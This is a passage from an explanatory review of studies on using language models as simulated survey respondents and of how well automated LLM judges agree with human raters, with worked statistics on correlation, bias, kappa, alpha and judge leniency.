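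*Answering the persona, not the person* reports that the simulated ranking reached about 90 percent of human test-retest reliability across the 57 product surveys, which contained 9,300 human responses. If repeated human surveys correlated at 0.90, the simulation would correlate with them at 0.81. The paper also reports a similarity above 0.85 between simulated and human answer distributions, measured as 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40 percent of people and 50 percent of simulated consumers answer 3 or lower, and no other gap is larger, the similarity is 0.90. Both companies have a commercial interest in the method's success.

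A simulation can match the human rating distributions closely and still have a low correlation with the human ranking, because the correlation depends on small differences between products, while the match depends mostly on the shape their distributions share. If most products get similar ratings, a simulation that gave every product the same typical distribution would be close to the human one each time but couldn't rank the products at all. Removing demographics from the profiles can have this effect. The replies may still spread realistically across the scale, but the model no longer has the incomes and ages that might lead it to rate an expensive cream lower for one consumer and higher for another.

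### Digital twins in 19 new studies

Predicting individuals requires a separate test, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* describes the broadest one. The researchers, several of whom had created the Twin-2K-500 dataset, invited its participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and privacy. To create a digital twin of each person, they gave GPT-4.1 that person's earlier answers and had it complete the same studies. They preregistered 164 outcomes and compared 1,784 people with their twins.

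| Profile | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the scale. Random answers reach 63 percent, which makes an accuracy of 75 percent less impressive. The hundreds of additional answers in the full profile did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics alone, but they did raise the correlation. The researchers explain how this can happen with two people who answer 2 and 4. Whether their twins answer 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, each twin is wrong by one point, but only the second pair is in the right order.

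Changing the model made little difference. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. The twins were not especially good at predicting averages either, missing the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. The researchers compare this to the error from surveying ten people.

The study identifies five distortions. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that twins differed too little from one another. Their answers varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers also describe stereotyping, because answers from full profiles were closer to those from demographics-only profiles (an average distance of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real person's answers (0.25). This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because human answers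 contain random variation that no prediction can match, while two sets of answers from the same model share its tendencies.

The twins showed representation bias, as they were more accurate for people with more education and income and for those with moderate political views. They also showed ideological biases, in that they trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, accepted hiring algorithms more readily and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and did not reproduce some well-known human errors of judgement. They strongly preferred default options in a famous experiment but not in a new one designed to reveal the same tendency, which suggests that the model had learned the famous result from its training text.

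### How much of an individual's answer is predictable

A correlation of 0.20 would be less disappointing if people's answers were mostly random. To test this, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, subtracted the average human answer to each question from each person's answer, leaving that person's difference from the average. They then used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart, to separate stable differences from changeable ones.

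| Part of the variation around the question averages | Share |
|---|---|
| Stable and specific to the question | 54.8% |
| Stable across all questions | 6.4% |
| Different on the two occasions | 38.8% |

People differ in how high they tend to answer whatever the question, which accounts for 6.4 percent of the variation. They also differ in their views on particular questions, which accounts for 54.8 percent. For example, someone may like a carbon tax more than most people do but a wealth tax less. Together, these stable differences make up 61.2 percent of the variation, the most that any prediction could explain. The simulated answers explained 5.3 percent, so noise in the human answers accounts for only part of the failure.

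The model captured about a tenth of the stable variation specific to a question. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58 percent, and not all of it, because that answer also contained noise. A researcher with those earlier answers would hardly need a simulation, but the comparison shows that much more of this variation is predictable. The profiles also contained more useful information than the model extracted. A statistical model that used the same profiles and learned from other people's answers to each question explained 15.4 percent of the variation around the averages.

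Ahn and colleagues also compared language models with a baseline that predicted each person's answer using the average answer of other participants. The table shows accuracy out of 100. The researchers calculated accuracy differently in each dataset, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset and model | Language model | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 new twin studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
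| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science studies, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The average answer was more accurate than the simulation every time, although it contains no information about the individual. In Twin-2K-500, people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.6. The language model reached 89 percent of that ceiling, and the average answer reached 93 percent. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a simulation has captured individuals. The average isn't available for a question that no one has answered yet, so a simulation could still be useful there.

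The model captured about a quarter of the stable variation specific to each question on ten questions about support for policies, but only about 1 percent on 29 other questions. Earlier answers probably help most when they are closely related to the new question. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether the profiles lacked information relevant to the other 29 questions or the model failed to use it.

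Fine-tuning (training a model further on human answers) did not solve the problem. In the twin studies, it made the simulated answers vary by a more realistic amount but match the wrong people more often. The typical spread of the answers rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, while the share of variation around the averages that the model captured through question-specific differences fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent.

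### What interviews and earlier answers add

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) presents the best case for fuller profiles. An automated interviewer asked 1,052 participants about their life stories and their views on current issues. A language model then used each participant's transcript to answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

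Simulated respondents built from interviews matched 68.85 percent of people's answers, while people repeated 81.25 percent of their own answers when asked again. The widely quoted 85 percent is the first figure divided by the second. Random guessing would have matched 27 percent, but always choosing the most popular answer would have matched more, so simulations built from other profiles are a more informative comparison. The same ratio was 71 percent with demographics alone and 70 percent with a short self-description. Interviews therefore added roughly 11 correct answers per 100 over demographics alone.

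In a later revision, Park and colleagues repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also combined the interviews with people's other survey answers. They checked whether the simulated answers were closer to the real person's answers than to those the model gave without a profile. With demographics alone, the simulated answers matched the person's 61 percent of the time and the no-profile answers 75 percent. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the person's 73 percent of the time and the no-profile answers 64 percent, which reverses the lack of individuation found in the twin studies. The people themselves repeated 80 percent of their answers when asked again.

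The richer profiles also predicted personality better than the sample average did. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average error was 0.47 points, compared with 0.65 for the sample average and 0.30 for people's own answers the second time. Demographic profiles did no better than the sample average, with an error of 0.65, even though their correlation with the human scores was 0.73, so the correlation alone would have been misleading. In games where participants divided real money, no profile predicted people's choices clearly better than the sample average.

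Correlations between simulated answers became more realistic but remained too strong. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of survey questions fell from 0.36 with demographic profiles to 0.21 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.12 among the participants. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. Differences in accuracy between education groups also shrank, from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

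The newer model may partly explain the better results, but the questions were also closer to the information in the profiles. When predicting an answer to the General Social Survey, the model could see the person's answers to other questions from that survey, whereas the twins were tested on entirely new studies. The interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten, even after the team had removed 27 questions that closely resembled the interviewer's. Using a profile this way is legitimate, but the overlap suggests that an interview about one topic, such as politics, will help little with a survey about an unrelated one, such as shampoo.

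The researchers Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein co-founded Simile, a simulation company, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst, who joined for the revision, co-founded another simulation company, Prior Foundry. The study's design, data collection and original analysis were complete before either company existed, but the revisions were made afterwards.

Kamphorst and Bernstein also worked with the insurer AXA on a retirement study, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026). The study used Qwen3 14B to simulate respondents aged 50 or over in France, Germany and Spain, giving it either seven demographic facts about each person or those facts plus the person's other survey answers, about 175 items in all. The model's predictions of how likely people thought they were to be working full-time after 63 had a correlation of 0.08 with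 their real answers when it used demographics alone, and 0.28 when it used the fuller profiles. Over 15 questions, the fuller profiles also reduced the average error in the answer distributions by about a third. With demographics alone, nearly every simulated respondent solved a compound-interest problem that many real people got wrong.

The team then tried to reproduce an older American study of 270 working adults, using profiles from the 2004 General Social Survey. That study found that financial knowledge, a focus on the future and tolerance of risk all predict saving for retirement, and that the effect of each depends on the other two (a three-way interaction).

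| Standardised effect on saving | Original study | Demographics only | Fuller profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial knowledge | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Focus on the future | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Risk tolerance × focus on the future | 0.13 | not significant | −0.09 |
| Three-way interaction | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

Only the fuller profiles produced a statistically significant three-way interaction, which had the right sign but was half as large as in the original study. With these profiles, the interaction between risk tolerance and a focus on the future had the wrong sign, and there was an interaction between knowledge and a focus on the future that was absent from the original study. Demographic profiles came closer to the original study on all three simple effects. Garzón and colleagues therefore have good evidence that earlier answers make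 simulated people more varied, but weaker evidence that they make the relationships between attitudes more accurate.

Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online research, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and also interviewed them, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Simulating each person from demographics produced about three times as much error in the answer distributions as asking the model for one estimate of the overall distribution. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones. Adding interview transcripts halved that gap, but the simulations were still no more accurate than the single estimate. Having the model give a probability for each option, instead of one answer per person, reduced the error by 35 to 48 percent. No method was as accurate as a second human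 sample.

Prolific benefits if companies keep paying for human respondents, and Simile benefits if they switch to simulated ones. But the two sets of results are compatible, because interviews can help a model distinguish one person from another without making the simulated people's combined answers more accurate than a direct estimate. According to Research Live, the method that was worst at reproducing distributions was also among the best at predicting the most popular answer, so a different measure could have reversed the study's conclusion about that method.

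*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from demographic profiles on 31 World Values Survey questions. Llama 2 13B matched 37.0 percent of Americans' answers without a profile and 36.6 percent with eight demographic details. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 39.1 and 39.8 percent. Random guessing would have matched 27.3 percent. Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The share of exact matches is also a poor measure of whether a profile helps tell people apart. In the twin studies, adding demographics to an empty profile raised accuracy by only about one percentage point but nearly doubled the correlation across people.

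## Scores from automated judges and from human raters

Free-text answers need a rater, unlike multiple-choice answers. Suppose a woman asked about raising the minimum wage says, "I'd vote for it, the girls at work can't live on what they make", and her simulated counterpart says, "I'm in favour, pay hasn't kept up with rent." The two answers share almost no words, but both support the increase. Whether they count as a match depends on whether the researcher cares about the opinion, the reason or the wording. The score therefore reflects the rater's standards as well as the quality of the simulation.

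### What a rater can judge

A rater can judge whether an answer is plausible, fits the profile, or matches what the person actually said. Suppose the 58-year-old pharmacy worker in the first invented profile were a real woman who supports the higher minimum wage.

| Simulated answer | Plausible | Fits the profile | Matches her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm for it. People I work with can't live on their pay." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
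| "I'm against it. They'd cut my hours at the pharmacy." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I'm against it. I couldn't pay my restaurant staff that much." | Yes | No | No |

All three answers would pass a plausibility test like the one Argyle and colleagues ran, and so would a simulation in which everyone opposed the law. Checking whether an answer fits the respondent's profile shows whether the model used that information. It can't show that the answer is right, because real people with the same profile disagree. It may also favor stereotyped answers, since the most typical answer for a group fits the profile best. Testing individual-level agreement requires comparing the simulated answer with the respondent's real one.

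Even people find it hard to judge what someone else would say. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models imitate particular people, includes a human baseline. Three expert annotators saw a social media user's earlier posts and four replies to a new post, only one of which the user had written. Over 50 such sets, they picked the right reply 64 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A rater who sees only the profile will therefore accept many answers that the person would not have given.

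Researchers who need only group-level agreement can have raters sort every answer, human or simulated, into categories such as positive, neutral and negative, instead of comparing pairs. The researchers can then compare answer distributions and demographic associations as they would for any other survey question.

### Similarity metrics, automated judges and human raters

The cheapest method is to measure text similarity with embeddings. Software converts the simulated and the real answer into lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates their cosine similarity:

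cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

A value near 1 usually means that the texts have similar content. A related metric, BERTScore, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking context into account, and averages the similarities. Both metrics can give high scores to texts that have similar content but express different opinions. "I support the tax because it is fair" and "I oppose the tax because it is unfair" address the same subject in nearly the same words, so they may score higher than two statements of support that give different reasons.

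Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, compared similarity metrics with human ratings, although they used general questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding instead of surveys. Each of 47 people rated ten AI systems' answers to 62 questions from 1 to 5 for how faithfully they kept to an expert's reference answer. Claude averaged about 3.1 and ChatGPT about 1.8, which the researchers express as a gap of 33.5 percentage points. When software measured similarity to the reference answers, the gap was 1.2 points, 28 times smaller. The two gaps are on different scales, and similarity scores often fall within a narrow range, so a small gap could still be informative. Stronger evidence against the metrics is that they explained less than 2 percent of the variation in human scores. The weak correlation was also negative, meaning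 that answers closer to the reference tended to get slightly worse human scores.

In another study that did not involve surveys, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), 30 people rated how well summaries suited a certain audience and then edited them. Their ratings correlated at only 0.37 with BERTScore, which compared each summary with the person's edited version. The task may explain part of the mismatch, because a person can dislike a summary but edit it lightly.

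Lin and colleagues built the AlignSurvey benchmark partly from 161 Chinese interviews about "common prosperity". One version of a Qwen model predicted interviewees' attitudes correctly 57 percent of the time, and another did so 47 percent of the time. The less accurate version's explanations were closer to expert-written ones on one measure of shared wording, but the more accurate version scored better on two other text metrics.

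An automated judge can account for negation and for different wordings of the same opinion. Its prompt contains the rubric, the question, the simulated answer and usually the real answer. The AlignSurvey judges, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, score naturalness, style and consistency from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the judges' scores. For consistency, the simulated answer must express the same main points as the real one, and the judge is supposed to deduct marks for opinions that the interviewee did not express.

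A worked example in the AlignSurvey prompt shows that automated judges can be strict. The real interviewee says that pay in the internet industry, and at his own company, has hardly changed in two years. The simulated answer repeats this in other words but gets only 3 out of 5 for consistency. Many people would probably give it a 5.

Human raters can use the same rubric. In a careful study, they work independently, see the answers in random order and don't know whether a person or a model wrote each one, or which model it was. Aledhari and colleagues also had each rater practise on five extra questions and let them continue only if at least 80 percent of their scores agreed with those of experts. The whole task took each rater about 60 hours, which is one reason researchers look for a substitute.

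When comparing simulated answers with real ones, it also helps to include mismatched pairs, such as a simulated answer and a different respondent's real answer. If these score nearly as high as the true pairs, the simulated answers are probably general enough to match almost anyone.

### Measuring agreement between judge and rater

Suppose a human rater and two automated judges score how well each of six simulated answers matches the real one, from 1 (no match) to 5 (the same opinion and reasons).

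| Answer | Human rater | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Judge A scores every answer exactly one point too high. Judge B is also wrong by one point every time, but too high on three answers and too low on the other three. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, uses two measures that separate these cases. With J for the judge's score, H for the human score and *n* for the number of answers, they are

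mean absolute error = Σ |Jᵢ − Hᵢ| / n

signed bias = Σ (Jᵢ − Hᵢ) / n

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Signed bias | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Cohen's κ | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Judge A's ρ is perfect because, as in the eight-person example, moving every score by one point leaves the order unchanged. But if a score of 4 or 5 counts as a match, the human rater's scores give two matches among the six answers and judge A's give three. A researcher who relied on judge A would report a match rate of 50 percent instead of 33 percent, and could not detect the error from ρ.

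Cohen's kappa (κ) suits categories. It compares the observed share of identical ratings, Pₒ, with the share expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

For AlignSurvey, three researchers labelled 644 interview segments as positive, neutral or negative. Two of them chose the same label for 79.3 percent of the segments. They would have agreed on about 44 percent by chance, so their κ is (0.793 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.63. The other two pairs reached 0.66 and 0.71. Most disagreements involved sarcasm, mixed feelings or specialist jargon, so an automated judge would have no single correct label to match for those segments.

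Ordinary κ treats a difference of one point like a difference of four. Both invented judges therefore score below zero, because neither ever gives exactly the human score. Krippendorff's alpha (α) is better suited to numerical scores:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In the version used here, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same answer, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole table. Unlike ρ, α falls when a judge scores everything too high, which is why judge A has an α of 0.69 and not 1.

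Agreement between an automated judge and human raters has no fixed pass mark, because the raters also disagree with each other. To find the human ceiling, researchers usually compare each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores. They then compare the judge's scores with the human average in the same way.

### Judges that order answers about as well as people do

AlignSurvey is the most directly relevant study because Lin and colleagues tested their judges on the simulated interview answers themselves. Three experts compared pairs of simulated answers to the same question and said which they preferred overall. The experts agreed fairly well with one another (κ = 0.68, α = 0.72), and their combined preferences correlated with the automated scores (ρ = 0.73, Pearson's r = 0.74).

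This is good evidence that automated judges can pick the better of two simulated interview answers. It is weaker evidence about validity, because an overall preference combines fluency and style with content. In the benchmark's results, further training on interviews and surveys raised a small Qwen model's naturalness score from 3.39 to 3.98 but its consistency score only from 2.79 to 3.01. Experts and judges could agree that the answers became more natural but disagree about whether they became more consistent. The experts chose between answers instead of scoring them, so there are no human scores for calculating the judges' signed bias.

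Du and colleagues came closer to testing whether simulated replies match a particular person's. Their judge, GPT-5, compared a simulated reply with the person's real one and scored how similar they were in opinion, logic and style, from 1 to 5. In a second task, it chose which of four replies best fitted the person. The replies came from Chinese social media posts, Telegram messages and characters in novels, not surveys. Three annotators scored 50 items for each task. GPT-5 gave low scores overall, and even the best model averaged only 2.13 across the three kinds of text.

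Two further studies compared judges with the human ceiling on other material. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) had language models continue real meetings and debates. Five people and OpenAI's o4-mini then scored 54 real and simulated conversations from 1 to 10 for consistency and collaborativeness. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 to score how well AI assistants' replies supported users' control over their own decisions, for example by asking about missing information. A group of 468 online workers also scored 900 of these replies, with about five workers per reply.

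| Study and task | Measure | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, similarity to the real reply | ρ | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Du and colleagues, best of four replies | κ | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Kamoi and colleagues, consistency | ρ | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Kamoi and colleagues, collaborativeness | ρ | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Sturgeon and colleagues, support for users' control | α | 0.58 | 0.32 |

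In all five comparisons, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, or better. But some samples are small. With 50 items, a ρ of 0.59 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.76, so Du and colleagues' judge could be clearly worse or clearly better than a human annotator.

Sturgeon and colleagues have the largest sample, and their result is also evidence about the level of the scores, since a large constant error would have lowered α. But o3 only had to agree with the average rating better than a typical online worker did. This was an easy test because the workers often disagreed with one another, and trained raters might have been harder to beat. However, when the researchers read cases in which o3 and the workers disagreed, they usually agreed with o3.

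An automated judge can match the human ceiling on rank correlation and badly misestimate how common a behaviour is. Kamoi and colleagues also had the five people and o4-mini mark specific behaviours in 1,080 turns from 36 conversations.

| Behaviour | Turns marked by people, on average | Turns marked by the judge | ρ across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 33.4 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 18.4 | 23 | 0.61 |
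| Evasive answer | 16.8 | 38 | 0.66 |
| Unclear intent | 9.8 | 42 | 0.67 |

The judge found unclear intent four times as often as people did and interruptions about a third as often, but its ρ was 0.67 for both categories. If a researcher uses the same judge for human and simulated conversations, these errors may partly cancel out in the comparison. They will cancel fully only if the judge makes the same errors on both, which the researcher would have to check separately.

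### Judges that score too high

Tiwari found weak rank agreement and a large positive bias. GPT-2, an old and very small model, produced 300 answers to 100 questions about facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people and two small open-weight judges scored every answer from 0 to 100.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ with the human average | 0.26 | 0.30 |
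| Mean absolute error | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Signed bias | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Same score on all three runs | 97% | 92% |

Based on the mean absolute error and the signed bias, scores that were too high account for about 92 percent of Llama's total error and 76 percent of Qwen's. Llama gave the same score on all three runs more often than Qwen but agreed less with the human raters, so a researcher can't validate a judge just by checking that it repeats its scores.

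The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the gap. That correlation is far higher than in the other studies here, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were obviously bad. Simulated survey answers from current models are seldom so bad, and the judges were much weaker than the best models of 2026, so a bias of 23 points may be unusual. The judges' agreement with people also depended on the subject. Llama's Pearson correlation with people was 0.59 on factual questions but 0.03 on mathematics, and both judges' correlations were below 0.16 on writing.

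A stronger judge also gave overly high scores in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from real interviews with eight mathematics teachers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them. Four trained people rated a sample of 60, with three people per interpretation.

| Model that wrote the interpretations | Human average | Judge's average |
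|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 | 4.82 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.94 | 4.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 | 4.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 | 4.14 |
| Command R+ | 3.48 | 4.54 |

The judge's average was higher than the human average for every model, so the signed bias is +0.91, the same size as the mean absolute error mentioned earlier. That is about 23 percent of the scale's range, the same share as for Llama in Tiwari's study. Some of the gap may arise because the people rated accuracy, nuance and coherence, whereas the judge rated faithfulness, correctness and coherence. The human averages are also based on only 12 interpretations per model.

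The ρ of 0.60 between the two columns has a p-value of 0.28, and 21 of the 120 possible orderings of five models would produce a ρ at least as high. However, the judge and the human raters ranked the same two models lowest, and the researchers recommend using the judge only to eliminate weak models.

The judge's scores were 0.91 points higher than people's on average, but it scored some answers lower than people did. One teacher interview contained the exclamation "oh my god, that's a lot", which a model interpreted as astonishment. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it a 2 for faithfulness. In another case, a model turned a few hesitant words about being a maths teacher into a description of extensive experience. People gave this description 2.22, and the judge gave it a 5. Subtracting 0.91 from each of the judge's scores would correct the average but make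 the first error worse.

These two studies show that automated judges can give scores that are far too high, but neither study involved simulated respondents. For simulated interview answers, Lin and colleagues' results support the judges' rankings but don't show the size or direction of any bias.

### From single answers to averages

Averaging over many answers raises agreement between raters, just as it raised the correlations between countries. One example comes from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), which collected 2,500 replies from 25 language models to everyday requests. Raters scored the models' behaviour on five traits, including caution and wordiness. Three automated judges scored all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

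Human raters agreed only modestly about single replies. Their intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the five traits. Their average scores for each model were more reliable, at 0.31 to 0.62. These averages had a mean correlation of 0.51 with the automated judges' averages, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for caution.

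Noise in the human averages limits how high these correlations can go. For wordiness, the human averages had a reliability of 0.31, so the expected correlation for even a perfect judge is at most √0.31 = 0.56. The judges reached 0.53. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 25 models, but they suggest that some of the apparent disagreement between judges and people comes from disagreement among the people.

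Automated judges also agree with each other more closely on how AI assistants rank than on single replies. Sturgeon and colleagues replaced o3 with three other judges and found an α of 0.72 to 0.80 between pairs of judges on single replies. When they ranked 20 AI assistants by average score, each of the other judges' rankings correlated with o3's at a ρ of at least 0.91.

An automated judge may therefore be good enough to choose between two models for simulating a survey but not to decide whether one simulated respondent gave the right answer. In the study of teacher interviews, the judge's coherence score had the highest correlation with the overall human scores for the five models, at 0.67. Yet the judge gave the maximum coherence score to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people also rated, so the score was almost no help in telling them apart. The correlation also depended on tiny differences,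 because the average coherence scores for four of the five models were between 4.99 and 5.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that runs in one direction. If a judge adds a point to every score, the average of 10,000 scores will be one point too high, and its narrow confidence interval will make the wrong figure look precise.

Adding a second automated judge may not reveal the problem either. Tiwari's two judges had a correlation of 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with human raters. Contreras found a related pattern when the 25 models answered a questionnaire about their own behaviour. Their self-descriptions for responsiveness (how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request) had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' scores and 0.18 with people's. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. But if language models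 share tendencies that people don't, several of them can give similar scores that human raters would reject.

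## Why automated scores tend to be higher

An automated judge that is right about most answers can still greatly overstate agreement. When it decides whether each simulated answer expresses the same opinion as the real respondent's, it will accept some that don't match, which raises the score, and reject some that do, which lowers it. The net effect depends on both the judge and the quality of the simulation.

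### False acceptances and false rejections

Let θ be the share of simulated answers that truly match. The judge's sensitivity *s* is the share of true matches that it accepts, and its specificity *c* is the share of false matches that it rejects. On average, the judge reports a match rate of

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 simulated answers match, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. It accepts 475 of the 500 matches and 200 of the 500 other answers, so it reports a match rate of 0.675 when the true rate is 0.50. Subtracting θ from the formula shows where the error comes from:

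p − θ = (1 − c)(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ

The first term is the share of answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share that it wrongly rejects. As a simulation improves, there are fewer false matches to accept and more true ones to reject. The two errors cancel when

θ = (1 − c) / (2 − s − c)

For this judge, the crossover is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89. The judge's score overstates agreement if fewer than 89 percent of the answers match and understates it if more do. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The table compares this judge with two other invented ones.

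| True match rate | Lenient judge (s = 0.95, c = 0.60) | Balanced judge (s = 0.80, c = 0.80) | Strict judge (s = 0.60, c = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.5% | 26.0% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 32.5% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 74.0% | 54.5% |
| Crossover | 89% | 50% | 11% |

A lenient automated judge overstates agreement unless the simulation is very good, while a balanced one does so only if most of the answers are wrong. The overstatement is largest for poor simulations. The lenient judge also makes simulations look more alike, because the reported rate rises by only *s* + *c* − 1 = 0.55 points for each point of real improvement. Two simulations that are 20 points apart would appear 11 points apart.

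In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge was stricter than human raters, accepting 62.1 percent of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions while the raters accepted 72.0 percent. The judge's sensitivity was 0.85 and its specificity 0.97, so it would accept more answers than the raters only if they accepted fewer than about 18 percent. It rejected some answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. A judge of survey answers could also wrongly reject answers for being unspecific, since real people often give short, vague replies.

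### Judges that accept wrong answers

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 language models checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models had written the feedback in separate runs, and human experts had labelled the feedback from six of them. Most judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

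This leniency barely affected the average scores, because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would accept 94.4 percent of the feedback when 92.5 percent was valid. If half the feedback had been invalid, the same judge would have accepted 85.5 percent. The leniency is also hard to detect from the judge's accuracy, which would be 91 percent, slightly below the 92.5 percent achieved by accepting everything. The largest error that Jain and colleagues found was an underestimate, by a judge that accepted 75.2 percent of one model's feedback when 92.8 percent was valid.

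Checking code feedback is very different from comparing opinions. These judges also date from 2024 and 2025, but newer models make similar errors. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 checked other models' answers to multiple-choice questions with images. It accepted 84 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, so it would overstate the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy was below 72 percent.

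*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compares how four automated judges and clinicians rated whether a medical AI's answers to 50 items were suitably uncertain. When they disagreed, the judges were usually more lenient. GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 items and too strict on one, while Grok was too lenient on ten and too strict on four. Whether a judge seems lenient can depend on which clinician it is compared with. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the evidence of leniency was weaker in comparison with the most lenient clinician.

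The test closest to simulated respondents is in *S²-MAS* (2026), which describes a large collection of personas. Six people and two automated judges, GLM and DeepSeek, scored 100 personas, built from survey data, on five qualities. Each judge was within one point of the human average in 94 percent of comparisons, but such close agreement was easy because the human scores averaged 4.57 out of 5. Both judges gave higher scores than people did for avoiding unsupported inferences. The researchers then planted known errors in the personas. When they left out a piece of information, GLM lowered its score in all 24 cases and DeepSeek in only two, although the two judges had looked equally good when compared with the human averages. Planting errors is an easy way to check whether a judge responds to specific errors, but it only covers the kinds the researcher thinks of.

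Leniency also varies from judge to judge, so a researcher can't reuse an estimate from another study. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, reports large differences in severity between judges. It also warns that a provider can change or withdraw a model in the middle of a study, which would make earlier measurements of its severity useless.

### Why a panel of judges adds little

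Taking a majority vote among several judges can make the problem worse, because it strengthens whichever verdict is more common. If each of three judges rejects 25 percent of the wrong answers and their errors are independent, the majority will reject only 16 percent. Jain and colleagues saw this effect with their 14 judges, whose majority rejected 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected raised that share to 30.9 percent, while still accepting 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. But the team needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

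Voting should help when each judge is usually right, as long as the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

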